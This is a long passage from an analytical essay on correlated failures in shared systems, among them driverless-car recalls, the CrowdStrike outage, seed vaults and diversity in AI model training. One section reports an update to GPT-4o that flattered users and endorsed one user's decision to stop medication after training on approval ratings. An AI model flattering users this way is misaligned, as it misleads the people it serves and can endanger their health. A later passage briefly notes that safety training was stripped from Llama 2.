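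Most of this advantage comes from collecting all the reports in one place, which separate operators can also do. If all hundred operators send their reports to a common office, that office also receives a report of the fault about every four days.

| Arrangement | How often the fault comes to an engineer's attention | Share of traffic that one bad update can reach |
|---|---|---|
| One operator with uniform software | Every 4 days | 100% |
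| 100 operators with different software and private reports | Once a year at each company | 1% |
| 100 operators with different software and shared reports | Every 4 days | 1% |

The last row makes the separate operators look somewhat better than they are. Because their software differs, one company's report may describe a weakness that another company's cars don't have. But even if only a tenth of the other companies' reports apply to its own cars, a company hears of a relevant case about every five weeks instead of once a year. A hundred companies also need a hundred repairs, some of which will be late or badly done.

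But if all hundred operators license the same software, one bad update can still reach all the traffic, no matter how well they share reports. An assessor therefore has to check who runs the same software as well as who sees the reports.

### How airlines pool their reports

American airlines have shared safety reports with competitors for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

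The Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports. It removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out alerts, so an airline can learn from a rival's near miss even if the two fly different aircraft.

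Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times since October 2021. The FAA had the data but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

Aircraft at separate airlines can also share a fault. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft flown by different airlines crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The same flight-control software contributed to both crashes. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, but airlines with other models could keep flying them.

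Driverless cars have no equivalent of NASA's system. Federal rules require their operators to report crashes, but not cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The federal school-bus investigation began with media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). An Atlanta television station had broadcast a video of one case, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19.

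### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's safety record is good on average. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at the company compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads. They adjusted for injuries that people don't report. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians.

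Waymo later made similar claims, saying in November 2026 that its cars had 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

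This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on ordinary city streets. It is weaker evidence for fleet learning, because better sensors or easier routes could also lower the rate. It also can't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because the US has about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and a fleet with the same risk would average only about one death in that distance. Most of the early mileage was on city streets, because Waymo didn't open freeways to passengers until 2025.

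The comparison also depends on people continuing to drive. If Waymo's cars replaced every human driver in a city, researchers could compare the cars only with old records of human driving.

### Repairs that did not last

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after the repair. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin had recorded a 20th case by December 5, 2025, with a citation issued after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of the repair because most of the violations had come after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and the police don't cite every violation.

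At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November repair had changed the software, but it couldn't prevent a person from giving the wrong answer.

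Waymo's original diagnosis may also have been incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025. If the first happened in May, a release from August can't have caused it.

Errors in construction zones have been harder to fix. In April 2026, six cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognize the zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again. It began updating the cars on June 16 and resumed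 freeway driving nine days later.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents between October 1 and November 9. Nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere. On November 19, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for this problem, and at the end of the month it still had no final repair. The June update may have made such incidents rarer per mile, but we can't tell from the counts without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways.

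Waymo restricted its cars much faster than it repaired them. On April 20, 2026, an empty car entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and Waymo tightened the weather limits and changed the maps for the whole fleet the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). But in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

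Some repairs seem to have been quick. A Waymo car had a collision after following the directions of a police officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). It is too early to know whether this repair will last.

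### Failures that strike many cars at once

Cars with the same software can repeat a mistake before anyone has time to learn from it. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car misjudged the path of a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle and hit it. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup.

A much larger joint failure happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a stop where drivers take turns, but many of them stopped and waited for remote help. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the substation.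 Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand.

Most of the cars' individual decisions were probably right. Waymo said afterward that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that their requests for confirmation had spiked. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, at unrelated times, and a remote worker takes half a minute to answer each one. About eight workers are busy on average, so twenty can easily handle the requests. If a power cut makes all the cars send requests at once, the same twenty workers need 25 minutes to answer them, while the waiting cars block the streets.

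Waymo could learn from this problem only after its whole fleet in the city had run into it. A test on a few cars might not have revealed it, because a few cars wouldn't have overloaded the remote workers.

### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, protects Windows computers with a program that runs deep inside the operating system. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a small data file meant to help the program recognize a new kind of attack. When the program read the file, it crashed, which made Windows crash too. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected about 8.5 million machines. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights.

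CrowdStrike later explained that the file used 21 inputs while the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never needed to read it. The tool that checked new files was also designed for 21 inputs and passed the faulty file.

The company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it sent data files of this kind to everyone at once, because it wanted to block new attacks quickly. A hospital that had cautiously kept an older version still received the file.

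The update was hard to reverse because many computers crashed again whenever they started, before they could receive CrowdStrike's corrected file. Technicians had to delete the bad file by hand, one machine at a time.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Releasing in stages works well for faults that appear immediately, like this one, but badly for rare faults. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per million miles, an operator needs about three million miles of driving. If a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, 1 percent of its cars would take three years to cover that distance, and the whole fleet would take eleven days. So the operator will usually release such a fault to the whole fleet before anyone sees it. Waymo's August release reached most of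 its fleet in mid-September, and the first failure that Waymo traced to it occurred on September 22.

### A flattering model that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small group first, but the trial didn't reveal that the model would praise almost anything users wrote. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. Users noticed the problem soon after OpenAI finished the release on April 25. They posted examples online, including one in which the model supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began to restore the previous version the next day.

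The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the new version anyway. It later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably weakened the influences that had limited flattery.

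People enjoy flattery, so a larger trial that measured approval would only have produced the same wrong result with more confidence. OpenAI corrected the mistake within days because the flattery was so obvious that people laughed at it in public. If the model had become only slightly more willing to agree with bad medical decisions, each user would have seen a few pleasant answers, and perhaps nobody would have complained.

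### Who decides what counts as a failure

People can agree on what a system did and still disagree about whether it failed. Austin's school district counted every illegal pass as a failure. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Waymo replied that its repaired cars were better than human drivers around school buses. The January 12 case happened at 7:55 a.m., during the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to drive. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, which lends some support to Waymo's comparison.

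If there were many operators, some might accept the district's standard and others might not, and parents or city officials could compare the results. A single operator applies its own standard to every car unless a regulator overrules it, as California did on freeways.

The operator must also want to repair the fault. Waymo has good reasons to, because it owns its cars and could lose the right to operate after a serious crash. An operator has less reason to repair a fault that its customers like, or one that harms others rather than its customers.

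Some failures are never recorded. If twelve lenders share a model that wrongly rejects all carpenters, pooling their repayment records won't reveal the error, because no carpenter got a loan.

### How much somebody has to understand

Fleet learning mostly corrects errors through understanding. Waymo's engineers had to work out why a car would pull away from a stopped school bus before they could change the rule. When they understood only one of the causes, the failures continued. In Alchian's example, nobody had to work out which roads were wrong, because the cars on them ran out of fuel.

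Fleet learning doesn't always require understanding what caused an error, but somebody first has to recognize that the result is bad and decide to act. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o without knowing exactly why the new one flattered people, and Waymo could take its cars off the freeways without knowing how to make them handle cones. Developers can also train a model on recorded failures and check that it repeats them less often, even if nobody can explain what changed inside it.

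### Trials inside one company

A company can also run different versions side by side and keep whichever does best. In 2012 an engineer at Microsoft's search engine Bing tested a small change to how ad headlines were displayed. The idea had waited more than six months because managers gave it a low priority. The change raised revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's testing team, reported that only about a third of the ideas the company tested improved what they were meant to improve. Such trials, like competition between firms, are useful because the people in charge can't tell beforehand which ideas are good.

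A central operator can even run some trials that rivals can't. Suppose it takes about 200 loans to carpenters to find out whether a model overestimates their risk. A single lender might not want to risk making them all, but an operator serving twelve lenders could ask each to make about 17 and combine the results. It could also choose the applicants at random, which separate lenders rarely do.

But a company usually judges all its versions by the same measure of success. Bing's test measured revenue, and OpenAI's trial indicated that users liked the flattering model. A rival with a different aim might have offered a blunter assistant, and people who wanted honest answers could have moved to it, whether or not OpenAI had thought to test for honesty.

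Versions from one company may also share the same fault. Waymo runs two generations of its driving system, but the recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes covered both. A competitor such as Tesla or Amazon's Zoox might have the same weakness, as the comparisons between AI models from different developers suggest. But if one of them could drive safely past construction sites, regulators would know the problem could be solved, and passengers could use that company's cars while Waymo looked for its own solution.

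Trials inside a company can therefore stand in for rivals when the company is choosing how to reach a goal that it measures well. They are a poor substitute when the goal itself is wrong, because the same managers choose the measure, read the results and can cancel any version that scores badly. An assessor can ask the operator for examples of changes it dropped because they harmed somebody, even though they raised revenue or user approval. She should also ask who outside the company saw the results.

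## Choosing how to keep variation and what it costs

A company that judges all its trials by one measure may never find out that the measure is wrong. Someone else then has to keep alternatives available, which costs money even in years when nobody needs them. Different remedies also protect against different problems. A bank that pays for a second cloud provider can keep working through an outage, but running its model on another cloud won't stop the model from misjudging carpenters.

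### Training models on separate data

One remedy is to build models that are unlikely to all fail the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out when this is possible. Suppose a model trained on a fresh random sample of records has probability q of wrongly rejecting a particular carpenter. If k lenders each train a model this way on separate samples, the probability that all of them reject her is q^k. When q is 20 percent, three lenders all reject her 0.8 percent of the time. If they share one trained model, the figure stays at 20 percent however many lenders she tries.

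Separate samples are expensive, so lenders might prefer to train several models on the same sample. Training often involves random choices, such as the order of the records, so repeated runs can produce different models. If the sample is good and an unlucky run caused the error, another run will probably judge the carpenter correctly. But nearly every run will misjudge her if the sample is misleading about carpenters.

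Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods whose results depend little on the sample. If we fix the random choices and change the sample, the prediction about any given person must stay the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. Then, for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that k reruns all fail is at most:

(2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 10 percent and ρ at 1 percent, on at least nine samples in ten, the chance that all three reruns fail is at most 2.7 percent. Using three separate samples would lower that chance to 0.1 percent. Methods this stable need so much data that using separate samples usually takes less.

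No training method can make up for missing data. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group that the lenders ought to accept. A sample of 1,000 records has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from the group, and then every model trained on it may reject the whole group. With 3,000 records the chance is 5 percent, and with 5,000 it is 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that some problems are this hard for every accurate training method:

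t = Ω(log(1/γ))

Here γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail a given person, and t is the required amount of data as a multiple of what one accurate model needs. Each tenfold reduction in that chance requires a fixed amount of additional data, about 2,300 records in the example. Training more models on the same records doesn't help.

Pooling data is sometimes better than training separately, though. If three lenders have 1,000 records each, there is a 5 percent chance that none of them has a record from the group, whether or not they pool the records. But if they do pool them, all three can learn from any record that one of them has. Both calculations assume random samples, whereas real repayment records leave out the people lenders rejected.

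Lenders that train their models separately may still build on the same foundation model. Suppose one foundation model in ten has a blind spot that gives any lender adapting it an 80 percent chance of wrongly rejecting the carpenter, while a lender adapting any other foundation model has a 5 percent chance. If three lenders adapt the same foundation model, picked at random, the chance that all three reject her is 5.1 percent. If each lender picks its foundation model independently, the chance is 0.2 percent.

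Training lenders' models separately makes each one weaker, because it learns from less data. If two models trained on separate halves of the data each make errors on 6 percent of applicants, they would both fail on 0.36 percent if their errors were independent, but could both fail on as many as 6 percent if the same applicants are hard for both. Cohen and colleagues give better guarantees for cases where a perfect rule exists and the method can learn it, but lending has no such rule. Their results are theorems about yes-or-no predictions, not experiments with language models, so an assessor still has to test how often the finished models fail together. Separate training has achieved little if that rate is close to each model's own error rate.

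### Deciding some cases by lottery

Lenders that share a model can still make different decisions if they decide some cases at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, recommend this mainly for fairness. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who argued that a person with a slightly weaker claim to something scarce should still have some chance of getting it. Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if a patient with hardly any claim to a medicine won it over one with a very strong claim. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places, the top 125 get places outright, and the next 250 enter a weighted draw for the remaining 125 places.

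In their simulations of this rule, the expected share of successful choices fell by about 2 percent when claims followed a bell curve. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected fell by over 20 percent. They also used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate giving job-search help to people likely to stay unemployed for a year. Choosing the people in the top quarter of predictions was right only 63 percent of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. The loss is small because the predictions barely distinguish between people near the cutoff.

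A lottery can also include only the people the models disagree about. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on random halves of the data and gave places to the people whom all 11 selected. Everyone else selected by at least one model entered a draw, with better odds if more models had selected them. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32 percent of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a lottery of the same size among people near the cutoff.

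Keeping variation helps error correction mainly by providing evidence about people the model would have rejected. Suppose a lender makes 200 trial loans to carpenters, whom its model would reject because it predicts that 12 percent will default and the cutoff is 10 percent. If the prediction is right, 24 of them will default, four more than among 200 borrowers at the cutoff. At a loss of $10,000 per default, the information costs the lender about $40,000.

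The lottery fails if a vendor draws it once and sends the same winners to all twelve of its lenders. An assessor can detect this by comparing the lenders' lists of winners. The lottery also produces no evidence about people too far below the cutoff to enter.

### Keeping a reserve in working order

A reserve keeps a variant that nobody currently prefers. It also lets its owner refuse the main system. A bank, for example, can't drop its model if it has nothing else to use. But reserves don't always work when people need them.

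During the Syrian civil war, the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas lost access to its main seed collection near Aleppo, but it had stored duplicates in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic. In 2015 it made the vault's first withdrawal, grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, and began returning fresh copies in 2017. The duplicates saved varieties that might otherwise have disappeared, but the center needed several growing seasons to multiply them, and a farmer facing a new disease would have needed the seed much sooner.

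On August 28, 2023, the flight-planning system used by Britain's air traffic control shut down because it couldn't process one unusual flight plan. Its backup tried to process the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff then entered plans by hand, but they could handle only a small fraction of the usual traffic, and the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. The backup could have helped if a computer had broken, but not with a mistake in the software that both systems ran.

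People who stop practicing a task may lose some of the skill. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though many seldom practiced it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next without the computer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a similar problem in medicine. At four Polish centers, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI, and in 22 percent of those done without AI afterward. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes at the centers might explain part of the drop.

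The reserve must also be large enough. If a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and its staff decide 50 of them without the model, they could handle about 100 by working twice as long. That is enough for urgent cases, but the other 900 applicants would have to wait. The lender pays the staff's wages all year, but it also gets 50 human decisions a day to compare with the model's. To find out before an emergency whether the staff can manage without the model, the lender can turn it off for a day without warning them.

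### Making it easier to switch and to enter

Customers who can leave a supplier can refuse its product, which gives new suppliers a reason to enter. Contracts can provide part of this freedom to leave. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, requires financial firms to include terms on data portability and termination in their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching and, from January 12, 2027, bars them from charging customers for leaving. But a bank can export all its data and still need months to test another model. An assessor should ask when the bank last moved a real task to another supplier and how long that took.

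Competition authorities can force a dominant company to share its technology. In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephone network, settled an antitrust case by licensing its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that other companies, especially young and small ones, then built more inventions on Bell's patents. They found no such increase in telecommunications equipment, where Bell could still keep rivals out by buying from its own manufacturer. Access to a technology brings new variants only if entrants can also reach customers. An AI startup that can copy a model's design but can't sell through the software banks already use may be in the same position.

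Open weights preserve more variation, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it or change it. This protects customers from a supplier's decisions, but it also prevents the developer from correcting misuse. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, and a user who wants to do harm has no reason to install an update. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

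Defenders of open release reply that much dangerous information is already public and that outside researchers can study open models more thoroughly. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict open weights and recommended monitoring their risks. That judgment was reasonable for the models of the time, but it doesn't help much in assessing far more capable ones.

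Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested a partial solution in 2025 by removing text about biological threats from the training data. Their models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material, but could still use it when it appeared in a prompt. Filtering would be harder for computer security, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

The security case is strongest for the most capable general models and weak for a program that only estimates whether borrowers will repay. Banks could safely share many specialized models of this kind. If a model is too dangerous to publish, its developer could license several vetted companies to run it. Customers could then choose among operators, but every operator would be running a model with the same errors.

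### Supervising shared suppliers

Regulators can also accept that firms share suppliers and try to make those suppliers more reliable. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 critical technology providers under DORA. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary, says they include large cloud companies, data centers, network providers and firms that sell technology made for finance. The total was still 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement by the EU's securities regulator, says the regulators started with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. An assessor can also search these registers for suppliers that many firms share.

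Britain has nine designated suppliers. UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, a July 2026 press release about the first four, says that regulators can demand information from a supplier, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it. These powers cover only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* reports that British and EU regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to share information and plan inspections together, because the same companies serve both markets.

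British regulators have asked for views by January 19, 2027, on how to recover the cost of this supervision through fees, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). In an earlier consultation, suppliers wanted to limit their compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability from suppliers. Suppliers may pass the fees on to their customers. High compliance costs could also discourage a small supplier from growing large enough to need supervision.

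Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports that EU financial firms recorded 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. About 29 percent, or roughly 980, began with an outside supplier. Two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption. The figures don't show how many firms were affected by the same supplier's failure, which an assessor would need to know to judge the danger of sharing a supplier.

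Supervision doesn't make the suppliers' errors less correlated, and it could increase concentration if banks treat an official designation as a recommendation. It also has a gap for AI models, since in July 2026 EU regulators told financial firms how to manage the risks of frontier AI but put no new legal duties on its developers. Wrong rejections cause no outages, so the incident reports probably won't reveal them.

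### Training for different preferences

A single supplier could offer more variety by training its models to serve people who want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, February 2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 models. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose the best of four answers to each. AI models generated all four answers, but the researchers curated three of them by hand so that two reflected opposite values and one was balanced. In reply to someone grieving, for example, one answer might draw on religious faith and another might not.

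People in every country differed widely, but the models' English answers nearly all favored secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. Only 41 percent of people had preferences within the range the models covered. That figure is uncertain because the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the models' answers, and it agreed with their own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time.

This uniformity also limits what developers can learn from their users. Developers often train a model on people's choices among several of its answers, but people can't choose an answer that reflects traditional values if none is offered. Sets of four independently generated answers included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single reply, the figure rose to 60 percent. Matching that rate with independent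 generation would take at least 23 answers.

One model with this instruction produced more useful variety than 21 models without it. Every training method the researchers tested also learned people's preferences better from the more varied answers. The researchers used the approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

The dataset preserves variety in what models offer, but it requires collecting all those judgments and deciding which differences matter. The two dimensions in the main study leave out many differences. The approach also does little to make factual errors independent. A religious and a secular version of the same assistant could give the same wrong dose of a medicine, just as corn hybrids that looked different shared one cytoplasm. An assessor can check for this by giving all the versions the same questions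 with known answers.

### Equal shares or less correlated errors

Regulators concerned about concentration usually look at market shares, which are easy to measure. In the market of twenty lenders, three models have 60, 25 and 15 percent of the business, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. We can use the formula for the effective number of independent judgments to compare the effects of equalizing those shares and reducing the correlation.

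| Correlation between the models' errors | Effective number with present shares | Effective number with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

Equalizing the shares raises the effective number by less than 0.1. Lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0.52 would have the same effect, and lowering it to 0.2 would have more than six times the effect. Even giving every lender its own model would raise the effective number no more than lowering the correlation to 0.32 would.

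The order reverses when the correlation between errors is below about 0.17, and equalizing the shares then helps more than removing the remaining correlation. Equal shares also limit how many lenders an outage affects, whatever the correlation, because the largest model would serve about seven lenders instead of twelve.

Reducing the correlation is worthwhile only if the models stay reasonably accurate. Suppose the lenders lower it from 0.6 to 0.2 by switching to models trained on less data. The average of their judgments improves only if each model's typical error grows by less than about 18 percent. Lenders that add their own repayment records may avoid this tradeoff, because new information can make a model both more accurate and less correlated with the others.

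A regulator can cap a supplier's market share, but it can't simply order two developers to make different mistakes. It could require lenders to report how often their models fail on the same test cases, so that buyers would know whether a second supplier's models make different mistakes from the first's.

### When a single standard is better

Variation does harm when people need their equipment to work together. American cities once used many sizes of hose coupling, and nobody learned anything useful from the variety. When crews from other cities came to help fight a fire in Baltimore in February 1904, many of their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants. The fire burned for about 30 hours and destroyed more than 1,500 buildings.

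A common minimum is also better when one failure is enough to harm everyone. If twenty laboratories each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous virus, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. Independence makes it less likely that they all fail together, but a single release can start a pandemic. The same reasoning supports strict common rules for AI models that could help somebody make such a virus, even if the rules leave fewer developers in the market.

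Some decisions also require consistency. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court has to judge each defendant on the evidence in that case, not divide a limited supply of verdicts among defendants. Two people with the same evidence against them should get the same verdict, even if courts could learn something by varying it.

Sometimes people can compare the alternatives before they settle on one. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited designs for a new encryption standard. It accepted 15 candidates, let cryptographers around the world look for weaknesses in them, and chose a Belgian design in 2000. A serious flaw in that design would now expose banks and governments everywhere. But because so many people depend on it, researchers have examined it far more thoroughly than they would have examined a separate design for each bank.
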